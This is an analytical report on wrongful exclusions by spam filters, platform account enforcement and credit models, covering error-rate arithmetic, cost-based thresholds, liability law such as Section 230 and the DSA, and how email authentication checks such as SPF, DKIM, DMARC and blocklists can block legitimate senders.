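# Who pays when automated filters shut out legitimate senders, account holders and borrowers

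## What is a wrongful exclusion, and why is its cost easy to miss?

Mailbox providers, social networks and lenders use software to decide whom to accept or turn away. A spam filter sorts incoming mail, an enforcement system suspends accounts that appear to break a platform's rules, and a credit model estimates how likely an applicant is to default, or stop repaying. In this report, a gatekeeper is an organisation that makes decisions this way, and the excluded party is the sender, account holder or applicant it turns away.

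A wrongful exclusion occurs when a gatekeeper refuses someone who meets its own stated standard. For example, a mailbox provider might file a food bank's monthly appeal as spam even though the recipients are donors who signed up for it. On social media, Athenia Rodney, who has run the group JuneteenthNY for 17 years, lost her accounts over alleged child exploitation material when in fact hackers had seized them, according to The Next Web's *Meta's AI is deleting accounts* (2026). In lending, the typical case is a lender turning down an applicant who would have repaid.

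That definition takes the gatekeeper's rules as given. A platform that bans all political advertising and takes down a candidate's advert has made no error in this sense, even if the rule is bad. A wrongful exclusion also need not be careless. A lender may reasonably refuse an applicant with a one-in-four chance of default, but most such applicants would repay, so the refusal may exclude a good borrower.

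### One name for the error

Engineers who build spam filters call a wrongful exclusion a false positive, because the filter tests for spam and a legitimate message tested positive. Writers on lending often use the opposite name. In *POTs* (2018), which includes a simulated loan-approval system, a wrongly denied loan is a false negative and a wrongly granted one is a false positive. *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) and *Confidently Wrong* (2026), a study of how language models apply eligibility rules, follow the same convention. In all three, the test is for a good applicant. But *CredWise* (2026), which describes a prototype tool for assessing credit risk, tests for default, so a borrower who repaid despite the model's warning counts as a false positive. From here on, this report uses "false positive" to mean a wrongful exclusion in both email and lending.

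### How a small error rate produces many wrongful refusals

Most of these systems estimate the probability that a message is spam or an account is abusive, and refuse anything that scores above a set threshold. A lower threshold blocks more abuse but also more innocent people. Where a gatekeeper sets the threshold depends on whose losses it counts.

The false positive rate is easy to confuse with the wrongful share. The false positive rate is the proportion of legitimate parties whom the gatekeeper refuses, while the wrongful share is the proportion of refusals that are wrongful. Statisticians call the wrongful share the false discovery rate, the term used in *Towards the Right Kind of Fairness in AI* (2021). The two measures can differ enormously depending on the base rate, which is the proportion of the population that is abusive.

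Suppose 1% of a platform's 1,000,000 accounts are abusive, and its enforcement system suspends 90% of the abusive accounts and 1% of the legitimate ones. It suspends 9,000 of the 10,000 abusive accounts and 9,900 of the 990,000 legitimate ones, so 52% of its suspensions are wrongful. The platform could still truthfully announce that it leaves 99% of its legitimate users alone.

*The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) gives the general rule in terms of odds. The odds that a flagged account is abusive equal the odds before the flag, multiplied by the detection rate divided by the false positive rate. In the example that multiplier is 90% over 1%, or 90, so a flag is strong evidence. But the odds beforehand were only 1 to 99. Multiplying gives about 0.91, which is ten abusers for every eleven innocent people. Changing nothing except the base rate moves the result a long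 way:

| Abusive accounts, per million | Abusers suspended | Innocent people suspended | Wrongful share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50,000 (5%) | 45,000 | 9,500 | 17% |
| 10,000 (1%) | 9,000 | 9,900 | 52% |
| 1,000 (0.1%) | 900 | 9,990 | 92% |

The top row is close to one published estimate. *Thoughts on child safety on commodity platforms* (2022) infers, from a description of one very large platform's classifier, that roughly 5% of accounts were abusive before any enforcement. It estimates that the proportion belonging to child sexual abuse offenders is probably orders of magnitude smaller. So unless the classifier for that offence is far more accurate than the others, the accusation Rodney faced, which does the most damage to an innocent person, is also the most likely to be false.

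Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, publishes figures that show the same gap for posts. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025), the company mistakenly removed less than 0.1% of everything people posted that quarter, yet about one removal in ten was a mistake. People had posted hundreds of billions of items, so even a rate of 0.001% would mean millions of wrongful removals. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) shows that around 91% of removals on Facebook and 92% on Instagram were correct at the end of the first half of 2026, so about 8% or 9% were wrongful. Reviewers label samples of removed posts against Meta's own policies, as *Precision* (2025) explains. That fits the definition of a wrongful exclusion well, but Meta does the labelling itself, and the figures leave out suspended accounts. The figures also change, and Meta's *Integrity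 Reports, H1 2026* (2026) disclosed that a bug briefly more than doubled the number of false positives in late 2025.

In lending the wrongful share can be much higher, because lenders act on weaker evidence. The *CredWise* model flags anyone whose estimated probability of default is 23% or more. Its developers tested it on 56,311 loans that LendingClub, an American online lender, issued in 2018. The model flagged 22,091 borrowers, of whom 16,342, or 74%, had repaid. Its false positive rate, the share of repaying borrowers it flagged, was 34%. Much of the high wrongful share follows from the threshold, since a borrower at the threshold has an estimated 77% chance of repaying. Nobody lost a loan in this test, because LendingClub had already lent to all of these people, and the errors can be counted only for that reason.

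### The loan that nobody made and the message that nobody read

A wrongful exclusion directly deprives someone of a donation, a sale, a loan or an audience, and the loss can be obvious to the excluded party. Camille Hanson and her husband ran an English-teaching business from Portugal on Facebook and Instagram accounts with nearly a million followers. In March 2026 Meta flagged the accounts for deletion, citing fraud and deception, and rejected her appeal a week later. According to The Next Web, Meta said its older tools, not its newer AI, had made this ban and the others that the New York Times investigated. LatAm Journalism Review's *Meta's AI support leaves deplatformed journalists talking to a machine* reports that Bizzotto, who works in television, had to fall back on a temporary account with 300 followers and said she could not quantify the harm to her reputation. Some losses have no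 price. Karadeglija's *Canadian says Meta won't let her talk to a human* (2026) reports that a Toronto woman lost 20 years of memories with her Facebook account.

The gatekeeper usually sees none of this, because once it refuses someone, it loses the chance to find out that the refusal was wrong. When a filter moves a message to the spam folder, the recipient usually never looks at it and so can't report the mistake. This is a standard example in *Deterministic Apple Tasting* (2024), whose title comes from an old name for the problem, since you learn whether an apple is good only by biting it. A lender likewise learns whether people repay only if it lends to them. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) cites findings that tests of credit models on approved applicants systematically misstate how accurate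 and fair the models are for all applicants.

Repayment outcomes can be missing for most applicants. *Hidden Tails* (Mansouri, 2026) analyses a 2012 dataset in which LendingClub rejected 337,277 of 390,644 applications, or 86%, and whether those applicants would have repaid is unknown. Collecting more records of the same kind does not help, as a simple example adapted from the paper shows. Suppose a lender approves 25 of every 100 applicants, and half of those approved repay. One model predicts that every applicant will repay, and another that every applicant will default. Each is wrong about half the loans in the lender's records. If all 75 rejected applicants would have repaid, the first model is wrong about only 12.5% of all applicants and the second about 87.5%. If all 75 would have defaulted, the figures swap. The lender's records are the same in both cases, so they cannot show which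 model is better.

Worse, the error can become permanent. *Learning the Truth From Only One Side of the Story* (Jiang, Jiang and Pacchiano, 2020) studies a lender that keeps retraining its model on the loans it approves. In one example, a type of applicant makes up a tenth of the population, has no features in common with the rest, and only just deserves approval. An unlucky early sample can push the model's estimate for this type slightly below the cutoff. The lender then refuses them all and receives no further repayment data that could correct the estimate. The loss keeps growing for as long as the lender operates.

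The excluded party may not know either. When a server accepts an email and then files it as spam, the sender can't tell that it missed the inbox. Some servers discard messages without telling the sender. A draft revision of the Internet Engineering Task Force's standard for email transfer (IETF, 2025) calls this "permitted in practice" but "extremely dangerous", and says it should be reserved for messages that are almost certainly fraudulent or harmful. Social platforms can also restrict people without telling them. The writer Jo Elvin noticed her Instagram stories falling from at least 10,000 views to around 800 and wondered whether she had become boring. She didn't learn that Instagram had restricted her account for "promoting" drug use until she asked its AI help tool (Elvin, 2026, *Instagram thinks I'm doing meth*). A refused borrower is told about the refusal but can't show that they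 would have repaid the loan.

### Proving innocence

Those who do discover they have been excluded must then try to reverse it. Rodney sent identity documents, complained to the Federal Trade Commission, an American consumer-protection agency, and messaged Meta employees on LinkedIn. None of it worked until the New York Times stepped in. In the Santa Monica Daily Press's *How One LA Small Business Defeated Meta's Algorithm* (2026), a business owner describes getting an account back after 155 days. Reversing an exclusion is harder when the company doesn't disclose what triggered it. Notebookcheck reported that Meta never told the Hansons which post had broken its rules. Elvin had to file an appeal before she could see the story in question.

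The gatekeeper records none of these hours. Once it restores the account, its records show an error and a correction but not the months in between, and appeal statistics leave out everyone who gave up.

### Costs to people whom nobody refused

False positives also change the behaviour of people who never suffer one. Paul Graham, a programmer who wrote an influential early essay on spam filtering, pointed out that a filter that catches even a little legitimate mail forces its users to check the spam folder, which defeats the purpose of having a filter. *"In vivo" spam filtering* makes the same point. Checking takes time even for users who find no legitimate mail there.

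People may also stay away altogether. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (2026) models a gatekeeper that audits applicants to catch cheats. An honest applicant gains u from access but is audited with probability p. Each audit wrongly flags an honest applicant with probability α, and those flagged face a penalty Δ, so the expected gain is u − αpΔ. If access is worth 100, the penalty is 1,000 and audits wrongly flag one honest person in five, then auditing half of all applicants reduces the expected gain to zero. Above that rate, honest people stop applying. In the model, cheats stop applying at a lower audit rate than honest people do, so between those two rates extra audits deter no one and only harm honest applicants.

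People who never apply don't appear in counts of refusals. A Federal Reserve survey gives a rough idea of how large this group could be among small businesses. About half of firms got the funding they needed and about a third applied and fell short, according to Fed Communities' *Key insights from the 2025 Small Business Credit Survey* (2026). The remaining sixth or so needed financing but did not apply. Some of these firms may have disliked debt or expected poor terms, so a sixth is an upper limit on the share that fear of refusal kept from applying.

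Wrongful exclusion also harms the people a sender was trying to reach, such as a donor who misses an appeal or a patient who misses a clinic's reminder. In a submission to the *Public Comments Portal* (2026) of the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, Joanna Klee wrote that when Instagram disables the accounts of Latino community organisers, whole communities lose a channel for mutual aid and for legal and health information. Readers lose something similar when a platform shuts out a neighbourhood news page, as in the case described in Poynter's *A hyperlocal news page falls victim to Facebook's AI* (2026). These losses are the hardest to observe because the people who bear them have no dealings with the gatekeeper over the refusal and often do not know that they missed anything.

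### More often, or more harmful?

Klee's complaint, like many others about automated refusals, contains two claims about power. The first is that gatekeepers wrongly refuse weaker parties more often, where "weaker" means having little money, few staff, a short track record or no other way to reach people. The second is that each wrongful refusal harms a weaker party more.

The frequency and severity of wrongful exclusions can vary independently. Suppose a mailbox provider wrongly blocks 1% of mailings from a large retailer and 1% from a small charity. The retailer writes to its customers every day, so a blocked mailing loses it an afternoon's sales. The charity sends one big appeal in December, so it runs a 1% risk of losing most of its year's donations. The frequency is the same, but the severity is greater for the charity. In the reverse case, a lender refuses good applicants with thin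 credit files (too little history to predict repayment well) twice as often as other good applicants, but those refused can borrow from another lender on the same terms. More accurate filters reduce frequency, while a quick correction or another way to gain access does more to reduce severity.

Testing the claim about frequency requires the false positive rate for each group, because the wrongful share is misleading. If the three rows of the table above represented three groups of users, every innocent person would face the same 1% risk of suspension, yet the wrongful share would range from 17% to 92%. News stories are also weak evidence of frequency, because journalists choose striking cases, and a couple with nearly a million followers is not a typical weak party. The stories are better evidence of severity, since they describe in detail how one exclusion affected one person.

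The theorem from Jiang and colleagues gives a reason to expect wrongful exclusions to be more frequent in some groups than others, at least in lending. The applicants a lender can permanently misjudge are those who least resemble its other customers, and the researchers warn that this may systematically disadvantage minority groups. Finding out whether real lenders do this takes repayment data on the people they refused, which lenders don't have.

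## Why would a gatekeeper accept mistakes that others pay for?

Every filter makes mistakes, so a gatekeeper has to decide how much suspicion is enough to refuse someone. The choice that minimizes its losses depends on how much it loses from each kind of mistake, and it may lose very little by turning away an innocent person.

### The threshold that costs least

Let p be the estimated probability that a party is abusive. Let C_wrong be the cost of refusing a legitimate party and C_miss the cost of admitting an abusive one, each compared with making the right decision. A refusal is a mistake only if the party is legitimate, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C_wrong. Admission is a mistake only if the party is abusive, so its expected cost is p × C_miss. Refusing is therefore cheaper whenever

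p > C_wrong / (C_wrong + C_miss)

This rule comes from the study of cost-sensitive classification, where some mistakes cost more than others. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) points out that it can be rational for a bank to refuse a large card payment that is probably legitimate. In its example, the bank earns 2% of a legitimate payment and loses the whole amount of a fraudulent one. Refusing a legitimate payment costs the bank $20 in customer annoyance, and stopping a fraud is worth $20. For a $1,000 payment, C_wrong is $40 (the annoyance plus the lost fee) and C_miss is $1,020 (the payment plus the $20 the bank would have gained by stopping the fraud), so the bank should refuse if the chance of fraud is above 3.8%. It should therefore refuse a payment that has a 95% chance of being genuine. For a $50 payment, the threshold rises to 23%.

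The threshold depends only on the two costs. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure*, discussed earlier, showed how much the base rate matters, but it affects only p, not the threshold. *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (2026) makes the same point about lending and other decisions, where the best threshold does not depend on how risk scores are spread across the population.

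Anyone can also use the rule in reverse, to work out the cost ratio that would justify a system's cutoff. *Fairness On The Ground* (2021) calls the probability at that cutoff the system's "implied threshold". The *CredWise* model's cutoff of 23%, for example, makes sense for a lender that loses about 3.3 times as much from a default as from refusing a good borrower.

This assumes the estimates of p are accurate, and often they aren't. Elkan warns that naive Bayesian classifiers, a simple and common type, usually rank cases correctly but give probabilities too close to 0 or 1, and recommends finding the cutoff by experiment. *Vandalism Detection in Wikipedia* (2010), which tests a filter for malicious edits, found that a cutoff chosen this way led to lower error costs than the formula's cutoff.

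### Losses that fall on someone else

Suppose each kind of mistake causes society a loss of 9 units. The best threshold for society is 9 / (9 + 9), or 50%. Now suppose the gatekeeper bears all 9 when it admits an abuser but only 1 when it refuses a legitimate party, who bears the other 8. The threshold that minimizes its own losses falls to 1 / (1 + 9), or 10%. The gatekeeper will refuse everyone with a risk between 10% and 50%, although society would be better off if it let them in.

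Suppose 100 applicants each have a 20% chance of being abusive. Admitting them all would let in 20 abusers and cost the gatekeeper 180. Refusing them all would turn away 80 legitimate applicants at a total cost of 720, of which the gatekeeper would pay 80 and the legitimate applicants would lose 640. The gatekeeper therefore refuses them all, because that saves it 100.

Economists call a cost that one party's decision imposes on others an externality. A gatekeeper can create one without malice or carelessness. Even if it measures risk and minimises its own costs perfectly, it can still refuse far too many people.

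The data that engineers use can leave out the losses of people who are wrongly refused. Elkan discusses a well-known set of German credit records with published costs of 1 for refusing a good customer and 5 for accepting a bad one. With these costs, the bank should refuse anyone whose chance of being a bad customer is above one in six. The 1 is the bank's forgone profit. Elkan criticises the cost table for measuring gains and losses from inconsistent starting points, but correcting this doesn't change the threshold. The table still has no entry for what the refused customer loses.

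### What makes a gatekeeper notice

A gatekeeper's tolerance for mistakes depends most directly on the excluded party's value as a customer. A bank that wrongly blocks a card payment annoys someone who pays it fees, while a mailbox provider that wrongly blocks a newsletter annoys a sender who is usually not its customer. The sender can't switch providers, because the recipient chose this one. A refused borrower can try another lender, but the lender that refused loses only the profit on one loan.

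According to internal Meta documents reviewed by Reuters (reporting reprinted in the Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*), Meta banned advertisers only when its systems were at least 95% certain they were committing fraud. By the formula, that threshold suits a company that loses 19 times as much from banning an honest advertiser as from keeping a fraudulent one. A small advertiser had to collect at least eight flags for financial fraud before Meta blocked it, while some "High Value Accounts" could collect more than 500.

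In the first half of 2025, Meta also barred the team that vetted suspicious advertisers from taking actions that would cost more than 0.15% of company revenue, or about $135 million. A manager noted that this limit included revenue lost from harmless ads blocked by mistake. So Meta did count mistaken blocks when they reduced its own income. Company spokesman Andy Stone said the documents gave a selective view and that the 0.15% figure was not a hard limit.

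These documents concern advertisers and do not count wrongful bans, so they can't show that Meta wrongly bans small advertisers more often than large ones. But a customer allowed 500 strikes is much better protected against false alarms than one allowed eight. Facebook users who don't buy ads also bring in revenue, but each brings in little.

A gatekeeper also has more reason to fix a mistake when the person it shut out can reach someone with influence. Athenia Rodney, for example, recovered her accounts only after the New York Times stepped in. She had been innocent all along, but leaving the mistake in place had become more embarrassing for the gatekeeper. People who don't know a journalist or an employee can't apply that pressure.

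### What the law charges for each mistake

A court can also make a gatekeeper pay for a mistake. In the United States, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act limits this risk for online platforms. It bars courts from treating a service as the publisher of what its users post, which protects the service when it lets abuse through. It also protects a service that restricts, in good faith, material it considers objectionable, even if the Constitution protects that material. One of Congress's aims, set out in the U.S. Code's *Protection for private blocking and screening of offensive material*, was to remove disincentives to build and use filters that help parents control what their children see.

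People who sue over a suspension or a removal almost always lose. The legal scholars Eric Goldman and Jess Miers reviewed 62 American court opinions on such cases and found that the services prevailed, according to Santa Clara Law. Goldman's *Meta Defeats Two More Account Termination/Content Removal Lawsuits* describes two further cases, which federal judges in California decided in April 2026. In one, Facebook had pulled campaign ads bought by Ligon, a candidate for the Georgia state senate, and permanently suspended his personal and campaign accounts. Ligon, who represented himself, argued that Section 230 didn't cover Facebook's enforcement algorithm because the company had created it. The judge disagreed, because using an algorithm to decide what to publish is still publishing. Another California court reached a similar result over an account that X allegedly used an AI system to suspend,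 according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025).

The judges in the two April rulings disagreed about whether a platform can be liable to excluded parties for breaking a promise to give notice or hear an appeal. Ligon's judge held that it can, while the judge in the other case, brought by the influencers Andrew and Tristan Tate, held that Section 230 protects platforms from such claims too. Ligon still lost, in part because Meta's terms let it reject ads.

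Those terms are a second barrier to claims against a platform. *Another Facebook Account Termination, Another Failed Lawsuit* (Goldman) describes a seller who lost access to Facebook Marketplace and sued Meta without a lawyer. The judge dismissed the case partly because the terms exclude claims for lost revenue and profits, which are what a banned seller loses. But in January 2026 Judge William Orrick rejected Meta's argument that its terms blocked claims by people whose accounts hackers had hijacked, though he dismissed the claims for the time being (Swift, 2026, *US judge rejects Meta defense on hacked Facebook accounts but dismisses claims*).

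Section 230 also often blocks suits by victims of abuse. In April 2026 a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of a suit over Facebook posts that allegedly incited violence against the Rohingya, a persecuted minority in Myanmar (Mealey's, *9th Circuit Affirms Dismissal Of Class Suit Against Meta Over Facebook Content*, 2026). But this protection is weakening. A judge let investors proceed against Meta over fraudulent ads that scammers allegedly made with its generative AI tools (Bloomberg Government, *Meta Set to Face Fraudulent Pennystock Scam Advertisement Claims*, 2026). Axios' *Meta, others lose appeal to drop thousands of social media addiction lawsuits* (2026) describes a ruling that Section 230 is a defence against liability, not immunity from being sued. In March a jury had found Meta and YouTube negligent, awarding one young woman $3 million and recommending another $3 million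 in punitive damages.

Cope (2026), writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argues in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech* that longer and more expensive lawsuits will push services to take down more of what users post. In the formula, such lawsuits raise C_miss, which lowers the threshold. The argument fits lawsuits over particular posts better than the addiction cases, which are largely about how companies designed their products, because banning more users would not remove a design feature.

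The imbalance is sharpest in a narrower law, the U.S. Congress' *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025), which gives a platform 48 hours after a valid request to remove an intimate image shared without the subject's consent. The Federal Trade Commission began enforcing the rule in May 2026, with a maximum penalty of $53,088 per violation (FTC, 2026). A platform owes nothing if it removes a lawful image in good faith, based on facts that make the image look unlawful.

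Suppose taking down a lawful image costs a platform $50 in lost goodwill and advertising. If the platform expected to pay the full $53,088 penalty for every unlawful image it left up, it should remove any image with more than about a one in a thousand chance of being unlawful (50 / (50 + 53,088)). If it expected to pay for only one violation in a hundred, the threshold would be 8.6%. Either way, it should remove many images that are probably lawful. Congress may well have wanted that, because a victim can't undo the spread of an intimate image. But a person whose lawful picture is removed has no claim for the loss.

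Courts also limit how much governments can make gatekeepers pay for the abuse they miss. Calvert (2026), in *A Win for Social Media Platforms in Texas Is Marred*, welcomes a July ruling that blocked a Texas law requiring platforms to monitor and filter content.

The European Union gives excluded parties more protection. Under its Digital Services Act, a platform that learns of illegal content and doesn't act quickly loses its exemption from liability. PPC Land's *EU finds TikTok and Meta in breach of Digital Services Act* explains that users can also challenge a removal or suspension, and that the European Commission has provisionally found that Meta's appeals process falls short. If the Commission confirms this finding, it can fine Meta up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover, according to SCL's *European Commission finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations*. *Article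 54* of the Act lets users seek compensation for losses a platform causes by breaching its duties.

That right is limited, because a platform that gives its reasons, hears the appeal properly and still reaches the wrong answer may not have breached any duty, so the user may have no claim. The first fine under the Act was for breaking transparency duties, including by misleading users with paid checkmarks, rather than for wrongful removal (Pingen, 2026, *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision*).

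### Mistakes that leave no record

Because of the selective labels problem, described earlier for lending, a gatekeeper that tries to count its wrongful refusals will miss most of them. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju et al., 2017) illustrates this with bail, where a court learns whether a defendant would return for trial only if the judge releases them. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists social media moderation among the other fields with this problem.

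Jiang and colleagues showed how a lender that retrains on its own records can get stuck with an estimate that is too harsh. Estimates that are too generous don't last in the same way. For example, a lender might refuse borrowers whose estimated default rate is above 10%. If it estimates that one group defaults 5% of the time but the true rate is 15%, it lends to them, sees the defaults, raises its estimate and stops lending. If it estimates that another group defaults 15% of the time but the true rate is 5%, it refuses them, so it gets no repayment records that would correct its estimate.

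A threshold that is too low makes this worse. With a threshold of 50%, the lender would have accepted the second kind of borrower and learned that they repay. So a gatekeeper that ignores the harm of wrongful refusals also loses much of the evidence that it is making them. Mistaken acceptances are far more visible, because defaults appear in the accounts and victims of abuse complain.

One partial remedy is to compare decision-makers who disagree. If a lenient loan officer approves people whom a strict one would refuse, those borrowers' repayments show what the strict officer is missing. This can't help people whom everyone refuses. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) points out that a model trained only on observed outcomes has to extrapolate to such cases and may be wrong.

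Lenders often use "reject inference", which means estimating the missing outcomes of refused applicants. *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) describes several versions, such as giving extra weight to approved applicants or extrapolating from them. Their accuracy depends on how closely the approved applicants resemble the refused ones, which the lender can't check.

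### When a strict gate is right

The points above about wrongful refusals can also apply to missed abuse. In one case from the Reuters reporting, hackers took over the Facebook account of a recruiter for the Royal Canadian Air Force and used it to promote a cryptocurrency scam. She and dozens of her friends reported it repeatedly. Before Meta took the account offline, a former army officer who trusted her had lost C$40,000, and at least four other military colleagues had lost money. Meta's own safety staff estimated in 2023 that the company ignored or wrongly rejected 96% of valid user reports of scam messages. Victims bore the losses from these mistakes, which cost Meta little.

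A gatekeeper can therefore be too lenient for the same reason that it can be too strict. If both mistakes still cost society 9, the threshold depends on how much of each cost the gatekeeper feels:

| Felt cost of a wrongful refusal | Felt cost of missed abuse | Gatekeeper's threshold | Compared with society's 50% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 9 | 9 | 50% | Right |
| 1 | 9 | 10% | Too strict |
| 9 | 1 | 90% | Too lenient |
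| 1 | 1 | 50% | Right |

In the last row, a gatekeeper that ignores most of the harm it does can still choose the right threshold, provided it ignores both kinds of harm equally. One company can also be too lenient with paying customers and too strict with everyone else. Meta's 95% rule for advertisers looks more like the third row, while its treatment of people like Rodney looks more like the second.

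The economist Ronald Coase argued in 1960 that such harms are reciprocal: sparing one party burdens another. A rule that made it harder to suspend accounts would have helped Rodney but could have hurt the recruiter's friends. Fraud victims are not necessarily more powerful than people whose accounts are wrongly suspended. Some are poor, and a loss that a rich person could easily absorb can leave them unable to pay their rent.

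When the people a filter protects and the people it refuses belong to the same community, that community bears the harm from both abuse and refusals. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) shows that if this harm is also roughly equal for everyone, the threshold that is best for society as a whole is also best for each community. A strict filter is then in the interest of the group it refuses most often. The condition fails when abuse harms one group and the filter refuses another.

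Users also want filters. Stone told Reuters that neither Meta's users nor its legitimate advertisers want scam ads, and few people would choose an unfiltered inbox. A gatekeeper that blocks too much wanted mail or too many friends' accounts risks driving users away, which gives it some reason to be careful even without a legal duty. Goldman and Miers argue that forcing services to carry content they would rather remove would reduce the number of people who get to speak online. The risk of losing users works best as a check when they can see the mistake, since a reader who never hears of a missing newsletter won't change provider over it.

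Under the formula, a strict threshold can be justified even after counting everyone's losses. If admitting an abuser causes society a loss of 81 and a wrongful refusal still causes a loss of 9, the right threshold is 9 / 90, or 10%, the same as for the gatekeeper that ignored most of the harm. So without knowing these losses, one can't tell from a low threshold whether a gatekeeper is ignoring harm to others.

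A strict filter is also right when refusal does little harm to the person refused. If a suspicious login leads only to a request for a code, which does 1 unit of harm to an honest user, the platform should ask for the code whenever the chance of abuse is above 10%, even though missed abuse does only 9 units of harm. Adding an accusation raises the threshold. Suppose missed child abuse does 900 units of harm. If a wrongful suspension does 9, the right threshold is about 1%. If the platform also accuses the account holder of the crime and this raises the harm to 90, the threshold should be about 9%. The same evidence may then justify quietly limiting an account while a person checks it, but not a permanent ban with an accusation.

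Counting wrongful refusals too heavily can make a filter useless. *Vandalism Detection in Wikipedia* assumes that wrongly flagging a good edit is worse than missing a bad one. When the first error counted more than 30 times as much as the second, the cutoff with the lowest total penalty was 100%, and the filter could no longer tell good edits from bad.

A single threshold treats a mistake as equally harmful to everyone, an assumption that *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* identifies as a weakness of threshold rules. Suppose missed abuse does 9 units of harm. A wrongful refusal does 1 unit of harm to an applicant whom other providers will take, and 27 to an applicant whom none will. The gatekeeper should then refuse the first applicant when the probability of abuse exceeds 10%, and the second when it exceeds 75%. A 50% threshold for both is too lenient with the first and too strict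 with the second.

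## How does legitimate email get blocked?

Suppose a food bank emails a monthly newsletter to 4,000 donors who signed up for it. About 1,500 of them use Gmail, and the rest have addresses with Yahoo, Microsoft's Outlook.com or their employers. The food bank sends the newsletter through a service that many other organisations use. Before a donor sees the newsletter, the donor's mailbox provider checks the server it came from, the sender's identity, the sender's history and the message itself, roughly in that order. The provider can reject the newsletter at any of these points.

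### The connection

When the newsletter service's server contacts Gmail, it reveals its IP address, the number that identifies a machine on the internet. Gmail looks up that number in the Domain Name System (DNS), the internet's public directory of names and numbers. A reverse DNS record gives the name for a number, and Google's *Email sender guidelines* require that name to lead back to the same number. Yahoo's *FAQs* explain that an address with no reverse record can look like one that an internet company has lent to a customer temporarily, rather than one that belongs to a permanent mail server.

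An honest sender usually fails this check because it runs its own server and nobody created the record. Often only the company that owns the IP address can create it. Gmail returns an error code that identifies the problem, according to Google's *Email sender guidelines FAQ*. Gmail also requires an encrypted connection and has a separate code for senders that don't use one. These codes go to whoever runs the sending server, so a sender with its own server sees them, but the food bank learns only what its newsletter service passes on.

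### Blocklists

Before accepting the message, the provider may also check whether the IP address or the sender's domain (the part of an email address after the @) is on a blocklist, a list of addresses and domains that its operator believes send spam. The most widely used blocklists come from Spamhaus, a security organisation.

Li, Lu and colleagues measured how many organisations use blocklists in *HADES Attack*. They examined 190 million bounce messages that Coremail, a large Chinese email company, received between June 2022 and September 2023 after other servers refused its customers' mail. Servers for 307,244 domains named a blocklist, and more than 90% of those domains relied on Spamhaus. Of the 100 domains that received the most mail, 53 used blocklists. The real number of domains using blocklists must be higher, because some servers refuse mail without saying which list they consulted.

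Blocklist operators find spammers partly by planting spamtraps, email addresses that no real person uses. Some once belonged to real people. If a food bank imports a ten-year-old donor list, it may write to one of these addresses and look like a spammer. It can also end up on a blocklist because another customer of its newsletter service sent spam from the same IP address.

The bounce message often names the blocklist, so the sender can ask its operator to remove the listing. Li and colleagues timed how long their own test servers stayed listed, and most operators removed them automatically after seven to 30 days. Spamhaus took seven days for an IP address and 14 for a domain. Many operators allow earlier removal on request, but three of the 29 in the study charge up to $500 for it. Another accepts requests only from the listed address, so a customer of a shared service can't apply. A week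 on a blocklist might not affect a monthly newsletter, but it could block a time-sensitive mailing such as a Christmas appeal.

### Proving who sent it

Anyone can type any address into the "From" line of an email, so providers use three standards to catch forgeries:

- **SPF** (Sender Policy Framework) proves that the message came from a server that the domain's owner has authorised in DNS.
- **DKIM** (DomainKeys Identified Mail) proves that someone with the domain's private key signed the message, and that nobody has changed the signed parts since.
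- **DMARC** (Domain-based Message Authentication, Reporting and Conformance) proves that the domain in the "From" line matches one that passed SPF or DKIM, and lets the domain's owner tell providers what to do with mail that fails.

None of these proves that anyone wants the message, and spammers can set up all three for their own domains. SPF can also be weak proof of identity. *Lazy Gatekeepers* (Czybik, Horlboge and Rieck, 2025) analysed 12 million domains and found that 34.7% allowed mail from more than 100,000 IP addresses.

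An honest sender like the food bank might fail these checks because it switched newsletter services and forgot to add the new one to its SPF record. Google warns that mail from a service missing from the record is more likely to go to spam. The record itself can also contain mistakes. Czybik and colleagues studied 12 million domains and found that 56.5% had an SPF record. Of those records, 2.9%, or nearly 200,000, contained errors or rules that didn't work.

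If a small charity without its own domain puts its free Yahoo address in the "From" line and sends through a newsletter service, the message fails DMARC because Yahoo neither sent nor signed it. Yahoo asks other providers to reject such mail, and acknowledges that this policy interferes with some uses the account holder has authorised. Forwarding also causes problems. If a donor's old work address forwards a food bank's newsletter to Gmail, the message arrives from a server that isn't on the food bank's SPF list, though the DKIM signature may survive.

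Some of these refusals are not strictly wrongful. A food bank that sends its newsletter without SPF or DKIM has broken a published rule, even if its donors want the newsletter. Refusing the newsletter because of a neighbouring sender's spam, or a fault in the provider's own system, is a clearer case of wrongful exclusion.

### Correct mail that fails anyway

Email providers sometimes reject correctly authenticated mail. Hager and Petrlic investigated reports of this in *The Fragility of DNS-Based Security Under Imperfect DNS Operation*, a workshop paper from February 2026. Over four months they sent 109,649 identical emails from six domains to accounts hosted by Microsoft and Google. Every email had valid SPF, DKIM and DMARC settings, and the sending server was not on a spam list.

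Google's checks caused no problems. On mail to Microsoft, the DKIM check sometimes ended in an error. How often depended on which company ran the sending domain's DNS and on the length of the DKIM key, the code that providers use to verify the signature:

| DKIM key length | Errors with Amazon's DNS | Errors with Cloudflare's DNS |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,024 bits | 0% | 0% |
| 2,048 bits | 8–9% | 0.1–0.2% |
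| 4,096 bits | 11–13% | 11–13% |

Hager and Petrlic blame the size of the DNS replies. A traditional DNS reply holds at most 512 bytes, and longer ones need an extension called EDNS. A 2,048-bit key takes up 410 bytes and fits, but Amazon's replies are about 140 bytes longer than Cloudflare's, which puts them over the limit. Hager and Petrlic found a Microsoft DNS server that doesn't support EDNS and concluded that this explained the errors. The error rates fit that theory well, but the evidence about the server is indirect, because it helps other companies locate Microsoft's mail servers and doesn't look up senders' keys.

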